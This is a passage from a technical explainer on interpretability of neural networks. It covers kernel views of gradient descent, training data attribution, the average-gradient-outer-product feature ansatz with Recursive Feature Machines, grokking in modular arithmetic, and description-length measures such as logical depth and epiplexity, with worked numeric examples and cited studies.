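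The wx example shows this if training continues. No line through the origin fits both examples, so w settles at 1.2 and the prediction at x = 3 settles at 3.6. At each further step, the first example still raises w and the second lowers it by the same amount, so their shares keep changing even though w no longer changes. The shares are about 3.1 and 0.5 after 10 steps, and 24.7 and −21.1 after 100 steps, with the prediction still at 3.6. If a network fits all its training examples exactly, its errors shrink to zero and the shares stop growing.

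Nobody can tell from the finished weights how much each training example contributed, because a weight of 0.6 could be 0.2 plus 0.4 or 0.3 plus 0.3. Domingos counts this merging as an advantage, because the network can use all its examples at once without storing or comparing them separately. But separating the contributions again requires the training data and the parameters from every training step. k-NN produces an explanation in the course of making a prediction, whereas explaining a neural network's prediction this way takes far more work than making it.

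The theorem is also too general to explain any particular network, because it covers every model trained by gradient descent, whatever its architecture and whatever it learned. Suppose two networks recognise basketballs, one by their colour and the other by their black seams. Both are weighted sums over the same photographs. Their kernels differ, since only in the first network would a pumpkin be similar to a basketball, so all the useful information is in the kernel. "It adds up similarities to its training examples" is like the one-sentence description of k-NN with the measure of distance left blank. A few words about metres and kilometres fill the blank for the k-NN model of flats, but filling it for a network takes the gradients of perhaps billions of parameters throughout training.

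### A network that learned a one-sentence rule

Courtois and colleagues used the kernel to study a network that had learned a simple task. Each input was a list of 64 numbers, all zeros except for two ones, and the network had to determine whether the middle of the list lay between the ones. After training on 1,024 examples, it answered correctly on all 2,016 possible inputs.

The researchers computed the tangent kernel of the trained network and found that the inputs with the highest similarity were those that shared exactly one of their two ones. They found it very hard to tell anything more from these similarities about how the network separated the two classes. A two-dimensional map of the gradients was more helpful, showing three groups: inputs with both ones on the left, inputs with both on the right, and inputs with one on each side. The kernel did reflect the rule, but the researchers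 already knew the rule and could recognise it in the map.

Domingos also concludes from the theorem that networks don't really discover new representations of their data and can be expected to fail far from their training examples. Courtois and colleagues tested this with a network that had to fill in the outlines of shapes. A simple rule solves the task by filling in every pixel that comes after an odd number of boundary crossings in its row. On test images the network's filled shapes overlapped the correct ones by 99.8%, but on a more complicated outline the overlap was only 51%. Courtois and colleagues take this as support for Domingos's view.

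However, they designed a network for a one-dimensional version of the task, and it learned the exact rule. After training on lists with 10 boundary marks, its error on lists with 20 was 10⁻⁷. When they enlarged one of its filters, it no longer learned the rule. So gradient descent only sometimes finds a general method, and Domingos's formula doesn't let us predict when.

### Kernels as stand-ins for trained networks

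A less ambitious approach is to ignore the history of training and fit an ordinary kernel machine using the tangent kernel of the finished network. One can then check how closely the kernel machine's outputs match the network's. The kernel machine's coefficients are fixed numbers, so each training example makes a definite contribution to each of the kernel machine's outputs.

*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did this for seven kinds of image classifier and for BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The probabilities that each network and its stand-in gave to the correct label had a rank correlation between 0.70 and 0.88. This means that for a random pair of test inputs, the network and stand-in agreed 85% to 94% of the time on which input had the higher probability. The stand-ins were at most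 about two percentage points less accurate than the networks.

The full computation took 389 hours on one graphics processor for an image network called ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT. Engel and colleagues then compressed each gradient to 10,240 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. This cut the time to 67 minutes for ResNet18 and 22 minutes for BERT. The correlations fell only from 0.78 to 0.74 for ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.80 for BERT.

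A kernel machine can give answers similar to a trained network's for different reasons, and some of its accuracy may not come from what the network learned. In *Gradient Kernel Regression*, Calder (2021) trained a small network to tell handwritten ones from sevens and fitted a kernel machine after each pass through the data. The kernel machine was already 99% accurate before training, when the network had random parameters and was right half the time. Calder suggests that the kernel's success may come entirely from the network's architecture.

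An untrained kernel doesn't work as well on harder tasks. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports a network that predicts the critical temperatures of materials. On one measure, the network's error was 2.11 kelvin. A kernel machine had an error of 2.24 with the network's trained kernel and 21.7 with the untrained one. Almost any sensible measure of similarity can tell ones from sevens, but when a task needs a better measure, most of the kernel's accuracy comes from training. To understand the network, a person then has to understand how the trained kernel measures similarity.

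### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new task, often with few examples. The model may need to change only a little, and if so, its kernel should barely change. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with over 100 million parameters, using 14 tasks and 16 or 64 examples per label.

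They computed the kernel before fine-tuning and used it to solve each task without changing the model. On 12 of the 14 tasks, the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance. With 64 examples per label, the kernel classified 89.2% of film reviews correctly and fine-tuning classified 89.7%. The kernel was much worse than fine-tuning at sorting questions by type, with 77.8% correct compared with 93.2%.

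Similar scores don't prove that fine-tuning works like a kernel machine, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the kernel stayed roughly constant and whether a linear approximation captured at least half of the improvement. Eight tasks passed consistently, based on thresholds the researchers chose by hand. Phrasing the task as filling in a blank, such as "This is ___" after a review, helped because the model had already learned to fill in blanks. The question-sorting task had only a colon as its prompt, which may be why it failed.

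*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) tested the linear approximation on four larger fine-tuned models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and found errors of 0.018 or less on two tasks. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) proved a bound on the error when a penalty keeps the parameters close to their original values during fine-tuning. Without such a penalty, the approximation may not stay accurate.

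For these tasks, a fine-tuned model is close to the original model plus a weighted sum over the new examples, with a fixed kernel. This could help explain why a model answered as it did after fine-tuning on a few dozen reviews. But the kernel comes from the original model and contains nearly everything that model learned about language, so the weighted sum explains only the small adjustment made by fine-tuning.

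### Estimating what a training example did

Training data attribution addresses the more practical question of how an output would change if we removed a training example or changed its weight. We could find out by retraining without the example, but *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that doing this repeatedly takes too much compute with large language models.

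Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect from the finished model. For the removal of example i, the estimate is

change in f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained parameters. Because ∇ℓᵢ is the example's loss slope eᵢ times ∇f(xᵢ), the formula is closely related to the tangent kernel. It again multiplies an error by a dot product of gradients, but adjusts for the curvature of the loss.

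This can succeed or fail in the fully trained wx model, which has w = 1.2 and predicts 3.6 at x = 3. The model's Hessian is the single number 1² + 2² = 5.

| Example removed | Estimated change | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.48 | −0.6 |
| (2, 2) | +0.48 | +2.4 |

The second estimate is poor because the formula assumes that the curvature stays the same, and removing (2, 2) reduces it from 5 to 1. Removing one example among millions usually changes the curvature much less, but removing many related examples together can still make the estimate poor. The actual changes also differ from the shares of 24.7 and −21.1 in Domingos's sum after 100 steps. Removing an example changes how the others affect the model during training, so subtracting its share does not give the result of training without it.

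For a network with a billion parameters, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes several ways to avoid computing it in full. Some methods approximate the Hessian. Others, such as TRAK, compress the gradients with random projections, as Engel and colleagues did. A third approach follows the course of training, which makes it similar to the path kernel. A fourth trains many models on random subsets of the data and looks for patterns in their outputs.

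One standard test of these methods checks whether their scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. Testing the removal of single examples is harder, because two training runs on the same data can differ by more than the effect of removing one example. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that removes 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 short texts and repeats everything with 50 random seeds to average out this noise. This takes 2,550 training runs, even though the dataset is tiny by the standards of language models.

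Larger tests usually remove a group of examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removed the 20, 50 or 100 training samples that scored highest for a piece of generated text, at most 0.6% of the data, and retrained the model. The retrained model gave the text a lower probability when the paper's method had chosen the samples than when any of three rival methods had, including a plain search for matching words. This is evidence that the scores identify data that affect the output, but it covers only four pieces of text and doesn't show that the scores predict the size of the effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

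Redundancy is part of the difficulty, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also identifies it as a cause of poor attribution. When 100 documents state the same fact, a score near zero for each one may correctly predict the effect of deleting that document without explaining where the model learned the fact.

### A few examples or thousands?

Attribution is often presented as a short list of influential training examples, like the neighbours in k-NN. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of attribution, because the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Whether a short list can explain an answer depends on how much of the answer its examples account for.

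Engel and colleagues plotted how much every training image contributed to an image classifier's answer, and never found a case in which a few images dominated. The answer came from small contributions by most of the images in each class. They conclude that showing only the top images, without the rest of the distribution, is potentially misleading. Their choice of kernel may exaggerate how evenly the contributions are spread, because they rescaled all gradients to the same length, and contributions were more concentrated without this. Text may be different too, especially when a model repeats a rare fact that only a few documents contain.

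A short list of training examples can still be useful when the examples visibly have something in common. In another experiment, Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and gave them all the same false label, so the network learned to give that label to any image with a yellow square. They then found the five training images most similar to each test image by the tangent kernel, and flagged the test image if at least three of the five had been altered. This caught every altered test image, with almost no false alarms. The five images did not cause the answer by themselves, since the network had learned the same thing from thousands of others. But a person who looked at them would notice the yellow squares and could guess what the network had learned, which they could not do from the complete list of contributions.

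## Can the way a network learns what counts as similar be stated briefly?

A trained network's tangent kernel takes a lot of computation and is hard to read, so a short rule for how training produces a measure of similarity would be more useful. Mikhail Belkin's group at the University of California San Diego has proposed one that fits on one line.

### One number out of a hundred

Suppose every input is a list of 100 random zeros and ones, and the correct label is the first number in the list. Euclidean distance counts all 100 positions equally. Two random inputs differ in about 50 of the irrelevant positions, give or take 5, so chance differences outweigh the one position that matters. By a rough calculation, if a nearest-neighbour model stores 1,000 examples, the closest one has the right label about two times in three. With a million examples, it is still only about three times in four.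 If the distance counted only the first position, two examples, one with each label, would be enough.

A kernel machine with a fixed kernel can still manage a task this easy. But when the label depends on a combination of positions, such as whether three particular positions contain an odd number of 1s, it needs far more examples than a model that can learn which positions matter and ignore the rest. Researchers call this ability feature learning. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) describes a popular view of it, in which a network first finds a small set of relevant directions in the data and then fits the best model it can using only those directions.

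### Giving weight to whatever changes the output

The first layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W, a table of weights with one row for each neuron and one column for each input coordinate. After this step, the squared distance between two inputs x and z is

(x − z)ᵀ WᵀW (x − z)

where ᵀ means exchanging rows and columns. The matrix WᵀW is therefore the layer's measure of similarity. Each number on its diagonal is the weight of one input coordinate in the distance, and the other entries are weights for pairs of coordinates that change together. For the lists of zeros and ones, the ideal matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else.

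Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that training makes this matrix proportional to the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(xᵢ) lists how steeply the output rises at training example i as each input coordinate increases. (These gradients measure sensitivity to the input, whereas those in the tangent kernel measure sensitivity to the parameters.) Under this rule, a layer gives the most weight to whatever in its input changes the output most. Deeper layers follow the same rule, with the layer's own input in place of x. This proposal is called the neural feature ansatz, where an ansatz is an assumption that people make first and test afterwards.

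One example has two training inputs and the function f = x₁² + x₂, whose gradient is (2x₁, 1). The outer product of this gradient with itself contains the squares of its entries and their product.

| Input | Gradient | First entry squared | Product of the entries | Second entry squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, 5) | (−2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Average | (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 1 |

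The AGOP has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a difference in x₁ counts four times as much towards the squared distance as an equal difference in x₂. If the plain gradients were averaged instead, the x₁ entries would cancel, because raising x₁ increases the output at one input and decreases it at the other. Squaring prevents this cancellation but discards whether a coordinate raises or lowers the output.

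### Do trained weights follow the rule?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, and froze the first layer of one at its starting values. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the network whose first layer was free to learn made significantly fewer mistakes on new ones. When the researchers displayed the diagonal of WᵀW as a picture, where W is the matrix of weights in that learned layer, the bright pixels were the ones where glasses appear.

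They then compared WᵀW with the AGOP. On four other face tasks, such as detecting smiles and neckties, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97. They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data (arranged like a spreadsheet), and the median correlation was above 0.85. The trained weights consistently matched the AGOP better than they matched the starting weights. However, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing, which probably makes the match cleaner than in a typical network.

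Part of the match is also automatic. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a layer's input is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to its output, which gives

AGOP = Wᵀ × (the same average, taken at the layer's output) × W

An input coordinate whose weights are all zero can't affect the output, whatever happened in training. The ansatz adds the claim that the matrix in the middle doesn't distort the pattern much. The paper's most general theorem holds for any first-layer weights, provided the later layers are random and extremely wide. It helps explain why weights and gradients agree, but not why training finds useful features. The paper's other proofs cover training only in narrow cases, such as a single training example or a single step.

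Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for the general idea in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*. Their theory of two-layer networks reduces to a fixed kernel at infinite width. At finite width, the theory matched the learning curves of real networks only after they added "self-reinforcing input feature selection", in which inputs that already matter gain further weight.

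The AGOP helps identify what a network relies on, even if the weights match it only roughly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick, and it was right on 90.79% of new photographs. The diagonal of the AGOP unexpectedly highlighted the eyes. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. When they replaced the eyes instead, using the AGOP to choose the pixels, accuracy fell by 27.22 points. The AGOP doesn't show which feature of the eyes the network used, though eye make-up is a reasonable guess.

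### A kernel machine that learns features

If the ansatz describes feature learning well, the same rule should also work outside neural networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added it to a kernel machine and called the result a Recursive Feature Machine, or RFM. It works as follows:

1. Start with a matrix M that gives every input coordinate a weight of 1.
2. Fit a kernel machine to the training examples with the kernel e^(−γd), where d is the square root of (x − z)ᵀM(x − z) and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
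3. Compute the gradient of the machine's output with respect to the input at every training example.
4. Replace M with the AGOP of these gradients. (Later versions often use its square root.)
5. Return to step 2 and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Users normally keep the round that predicts best on data they have set aside, according to *DANCE* (2026). In the example with 100 positions, the first fit would respond a little to every position but most strongly to the first. If it responds three times as strongly to the first position as to another, the new M gives the first nine times as much weight. The next fit starts with this better measure of distance.

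An RFM estimates M from limited data, so errors could build up from round to round. In *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) proved that in a simple linear version, M stays close in every round to what unlimited data would give. The error shrinks like √(d/n) for n examples and a problem of dimension d, so four times as much data halves it.

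Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested RFMs on the same 121 tabular tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% |
| The same kind of kernel machine with M fixed | 83.76% |
| Kernel machine with a fixed tangent kernel | 82.70% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The RFMs took 40 minutes and the neural networks 5 hours. This result supports RFMs as a practical method but is weak evidence about how networks learn. The kernel machine with M fixed already beat the networks by more than four points, and feature learning added only 1.6. Comparing the features themselves is more relevant. On 12 face tasks, the direction the RFM weighted most heavily had a correlation above 0.99 with the corresponding direction in the first layer of a trained network.

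### Sudden success at clock arithmetic

RFMs also reproduce grokking, one of the stranger things neural networks do. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a clock with 61 hours, 40 + 30 is 9. Researchers train a network on, say, half of the 3,721 possible sums and test it on the rest. The network soon gets all its training sums right but almost none of the others. Much later, its accuracy on the others rises sharply to 100%. This delayed success is a popular example of an ability that appears without warning.

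In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) gave such tasks to RFMs. An RFM fits its training sums exactly in every round, so the training loss is zero from the start. Its accuracy on new sums stayed close to zero for about the first eight rounds, then quickly rose to 100%.

During those early rounds, M was already changing steadily. Each number enters the RFM as 61 coordinates, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, so M has 122 rows and columns. The part of M that links the first number to the second gradually became striped. With three hours on the clock instead of 61, it might look like this:

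| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Each row in this part of M is the row above moved one place to the right, so an entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers. When the RFM compares two sums, this part of M pairs the first number of each sum with the second number of the other. The differences within the two pairs are equal exactly when the sums have the same answer, which is why this structure suits addition. For example, 40 + 30 and 50 + 20 both equal 70, and the differences 40 − 20 and 50 − 30 both equal 20.

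Mallinar and colleagues found the same striped pattern in neural networks that had learned modular arithmetic, where it also correlated highly with the AGOP. When the researchers supplied random stripes of this kind in advance, kernel machines learned the tasks easily and networks learned them much faster. The researchers also give theoretical evidence that the stripes let a kernel machine use the method that earlier work had attributed to networks.

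Grokking therefore doesn't require a neural network or gradient descent. Adding a few lines to a kernel machine is enough to produce both the sudden success and the same kind of features, which is good evidence that those lines describe something real about networks. But they don't make the jump easy to predict. Mallinar and colleagues tracked the RFM's hidden progress by measuring how striped M was, which requires knowing what pattern to expect, and by comparing M with the AGOP of a fully trained model, which requires having the finished model.

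### A rule that must hold when training ends

A different rule can also reproduce these results. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, call the ansatz an educated guess and derive an alternative from first principles. They assume that training includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, while the training examples pull the weights towards values that reduce the errors. When training has converged, the two pulls must cancel. If λ is the strength of the penalty, writing down this balance for one layer and multiplying by Wᵀ gives

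WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ hᵢᵀ

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ.

We can check the formula with the model f(x) = wx from the kernel example, whose training examples are (1, 2) and (2, 2). If we average their losses and set λ to 0.5, training gives w = 1 instead of 1.2. The model then predicts 1 and 2, so only the first example has an error, which is −1. Multiplying this error by w gives the loss gradient, −1, and multiplying that by the input, 1, gives −1. The formula yields −(−1)/(2 × 0.5) = 1, which equals w².

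In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, WᵀW generally matched this formula better than it matched the AGOP once training had converged. For most of training, however, the match was poor. The theorem describes the state that learning must reach but not how the network gets there. Much like Domingos's theorem, it applies to any network that meets its conditions, whatever features the network has learned.

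Boix-Adsera and colleagues then built RFMs that used their formula in place of the AGOP. These averaged 85.22% on 120 tabular datasets, compared with 85.10% for ordinary RFMs and 83.71% without feature learning, and they also grokked modular addition. So we can't infer from the success of ordinary RFMs which of the two rules networks follow. For one class of kernels, both formulas are sums over pairs of training examples and differ only in how they score each pair's similarity, which helps explain why they usually agree.

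The AGOP and the theorem's formula don't always agree. In one constructed task, the correct output is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, a small change to x₃ or x₄ alone has no effect because the other is zero. The AGOP averages over the training inputs, so it gives almost all the weight to x₁ and x₂. But the training data include just enough other inputs for the network to learn the whole formula, and it uses larger weights for x₃ and x₄ because their product has the larger coefficient. On a scale where 1 means that two matrices are proportional, WᵀW scored 0.994 with the theorem's formula and less than 0.068 with the AGOP.

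Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give an even simpler counterexample, a function that adds up whichever of its two inputs are positive. A network with two neurons can compute it exactly by giving each input its own neuron, so WᵀW has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If each combination of signs is equally common, both inputs are positive a quarter of the time. The AGOP then has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere, and raising it to a power doesn't make the off-diagonal entries zero.

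Tansley and colleagues also proved that the ansatz holds for networks whose layers only multiply and add, given suitable starting weights. The rule is exact in this case, but it uses the Lth root of the AGOP, where L is the number of layers, so people still need to know the network's depth to apply it.

### How the training data can defeat an RFM

Recursive feature machines (RFMs) can fail at modular arithmetic for reasons that are hard to guess from the algorithm. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained an RFM to add on a 61-hour clock, using every sum except the doubles, such as 7 + 7. It trained on over 98% of all possible sums but got none of the doubles right. When they moved a single random sum from the training set to the test set, test accuracy rose to 98%.

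Without doubles such as 7 + 7, every training sum has a mirror image that is also in the training set, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. The RFM's matrix showed that it had learned only this symmetry, which doesn't help with 7 + 7 because that sum is its own mirror image. Removing one sum but keeping its mirror image leads the RFM to learn the more general pattern. Removing sums together with their mirror images never helped.

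Tomàs and colleagues used this explanation to predict which sums a model would get right. They started an RFM with the matrix from the failed run and trained it on a random half of the sums on a 29-hour clock. They expected it to get a new sum right only if the training set contained its mirror image, and this held for every sum. Few descriptions of a learned model predict its failures so precisely. However, the researchers had to study the data carefully as well as the algorithm, and they tested kernel machines rather than neural networks. With another kernel, they had to remove 200 sums to reach 91%.

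Networks and RFMs also respond differently to bad data. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) trained both on sums, some of which had wrong answers. When 32% of the training answers were wrong, the RFM's accuracy on new sums was 68 percentage points below the network's. RFMs also did much worse than networks when some sums were repeated in the training data and others were missing.

To find the cause, Pasternak took the first-layer features of a network trained with 16% wrong labels and gave them to a kernel machine. With these features, the kernel machine was almost perfect at every noise level, even better than the full network. It can evidently handle wrong labels if it has good features, so the RFM's weakness lies in how it learns them. The comparison isn't exact, because Pasternak used the features after the network's nonlinear step, while an RFM only reweights and combines its original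 inputs. A modified RFM closed 64% of the gap on average, but it needed a transformation of the labels, an average over several rounds and a stronger penalty. In these tasks, the short rule describes what networks learn from clean data well, but it is noticeably less accurate when the data are noisy.

### Deeper layers and language models

Radhakrishnan and colleagues state the ansatz for every layer, but their RFMs learn only one matrix, which applies to the original inputs and corresponds to a network's first layer. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) extends the ansatz to networks that process an image in small patches, by computing the AGOP over patches.

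Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have received less direct testing. *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*, a UC San Diego article about the version of the research published in *Science* in 2024, presents the formula as a description of how networks such as GPT-2 learn features. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and no leading model seems to have had a comparable test. In the article, Belkin says only that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks select what is relevant.

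RFMs work well as tools for examining larger language models. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained them on the internal values of models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to detect things such as made-up answers. On one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, a detector that used RFMs was 93.8% accurate, compared with 93.5% for one that used logistic regression, a much simpler method. An RFM can therefore find useful information inside a transformer, but this doesn't show that the transformer learned it by the same rule.

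Other researchers propose different short descriptions. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) argue that when data are sparse, the best classifier's output at each training example changes only along the direction of that example. They found a weaker form of this pattern in a one-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic, and the pattern strengthened as the transformer got more new sums right. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) study how two-layer networks learn when they start with small weights. The neurons slowly turn towards useful directions while the loss hardly changes, then grow quickly as the loss drops. Kunin and colleagues still call it an open question what features networks learn and how.

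### What a person can learn from the matrix

The rule "give weight to whatever changes the output most" applies equally to a network that recognises basketballs by their colour and one that recognises them by their seams, so a person needs the matrix to tell the two networks apart. For colour photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, the matrix has 27,648 rows and as many columns, or about 764 million entries. People can still learn something from it by displaying its diagonal as a picture. This is much harder in deeper layers, where the rows and columns stand for neurons that have no names.

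Of the four questions, the matrix is most useful for answering which changes would affect the output, as it was for the lipstick detector. But it averages over all the training examples, so a feature that matters on average may not have mattered for a particular photograph. The gradient at that photograph explains a single answer better, and computing it doesn't require the ansatz.

The matrix can also help people predict failures. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put a small star in the corner of 1,000 pictures of planes and trucks, gold for trucks and black for planes. The matrix's diagonal showed that the network relied solely on the star, so anyone who saw it could predict that the network would struggle with pictures that had no star. It is harder to predict how a network will respond to new kinds of input. For the network that recognises basketballs by colour, the matrix might show that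 the balance between red and blue matters most, but not which of the two raises the score for "basketball". A person would have to test the network on a picture of a pumpkin to find out.

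## Is the code that trains a network a good enough description of it?

A short rule for how networks learn features still leaves people with a huge matrix to read. Some researchers suggest trying to understand the training process, whose code fits on a few pages, instead of trying to read what it produces.

### The case for the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what these lines do in an ordinary course. After training, the network has millions of weights, and even people who can inspect all of them can't explain how it distinguishes cats from dogs. Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists, who have the same problem with brains, to study how brains develop and learn.

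Their argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, they estimate 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games (800 moves with 100 options each), and nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. Any small set of rules for Go leaves out much that would improve a player's game.

Lillicrap and Kording expect most human skills to be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. A network that recognises everyday objects has to store many such facts. When people tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they generally couldn't get below about 100,000 parameters, and they couldn't understand the smaller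 networks either.

Lillicrap and Kording therefore divide the description of a network into two parts. The first is the training data, which nobody can usefully communicate, because a person who listened to a list of every picture and label would not grasp the whole. The second is the architecture, loss function and learning rule, which fit into a few equations. Engineers can change these to build networks for new tasks, but a trained network's weights are of little use beyond the task it already solves. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may still find a compact language for describing trained networks.

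### Is the code clearer because it is shorter?

Ierusalem and Senin (2019) reply in *What Does It Mean to Understand?* that understanding a network's code doesn't mean understanding the network. They also doubt that length is what matters, arguing that we would still understand the code better if a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code.

ARC's small networks are nearly a real example. The one with 432 parameters takes up 13,824 bits. A program of 100 lines with 50 characters each takes up about 40,000 bits, nearly three times as many, but a programmer could still explain every line.

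Ierusalem and Senin think code is clear because programmers can trace the effects of a mistake in it, whereas people can't always tell what a mistake in a network's architecture will do. By the test they propose, if someone claimed that the best network for a task has 100 layers, a person who understood networks could answer that 101 would be better. This standard is very demanding, but it is better than length because it measures what people can predict from a description.

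### A chess move with 918,912 reasons

Short code can produce results that are hard to understand, even when the program learns nothing. Many chess programs have used minimax. The program considers each of its possible moves, then each reply, and so on for a fixed number of turns, and scores the positions it reaches. It assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the replies to one move lead to scores of 5 and −9, and the replies to another lead to 1 and 2. Minimax picks the second move because its worst outcome is 1 instead of −9.

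Suppose the program moves its rook and someone asks why. The full reason is that it examined 918,912 moves and countermoves, and the rook move had the best worst-case outcome. A human player who had moved a queen might say that they saw no checkmate, but it seemed time to attack and a bishop could join in next. That explanation may be partly made up afterwards, but another player can learn from it or argue with it. The program's reason is exact and can help an engineer improve the search, for instance by making it look further ahead, but a chess player can't learn from it what is good about the rook move.

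Some questions about minimax have short answers. One strong sequence of replies can be enough to show why the program rejected a move, but explaining why it rated the rook move highly means covering every reply the opponent could make.

In principle, minimax could also play Go perfectly by following every possible game to its end. The program would be only a little longer than the one for tic-tac-toe, since mainly the rules would differ, but in practice it would never finish. So Go has a short description if running time doesn't matter, but Lillicrap and Kording were looking for a compact way to judge a position immediately.

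### Descriptions that take a long time to unpack

The standard measure of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, ignores running time. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits and then stops. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount.

A trained network's weights are also a string of bits. If the hardware does its arithmetic the same way every time, anyone can reproduce the weights from the training code, the training data and the random seed, a number that determines every random choice in training. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights therefore can't be much greater than the combined length of the code, data and seed.

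For most networks, the data make up nearly all of that length. But AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its learning algorithm and the rules of the games are short. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical information theory therefore seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though it needed megabytes of weights to store what it had learned. AlphaZero also weakens Lillicrap and Kording's explanation. Its weights are hard to read although they contain no facts about the world outside the games, so the complexity of that world can't be the only reason networks are hard to understand.

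The computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth that takes running time into account. *Measuring complexity* (2019) defines the depth of a string as the least time in which a program can output it, counting only programs whose length is within a chosen number of bits of the shortest. If only the shortest program counted, the measure would be unstable, because two programs of nearly equal length can have very different running times.

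A million 1s in a row have little depth, since a short program prints them quickly. A random string also has little depth, because its shortest program contains the string and prints it. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) explains that the digits of π have more depth, because a short program can produce them but must do considerable calculation first.

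Bennett wanted to distinguish a system that is capable of complex behaviour from one in which that behaviour has occurred. Training code and trained weights differ in much the same way. The weights are probably deep in Bennett's sense, since nobody knows a similarly short program that produces them much faster than training does.

### How much structure can a limited observer find?

Logical depth doesn't distinguish between a long computation that creates useful patterns and one that only scrambles its input. Finzi and colleagues try to separate the two with a measure they call epiplexity. Among all programs that run within a given time limit, they look for the one that minimises

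length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data using it

The length of this best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can find. The remaining bits look random to that observer.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the difference with rows of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

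| Rule | New value of a cell | What the models could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's value | Everything, quickly |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | Nothing |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | More and more, the longer they trained |

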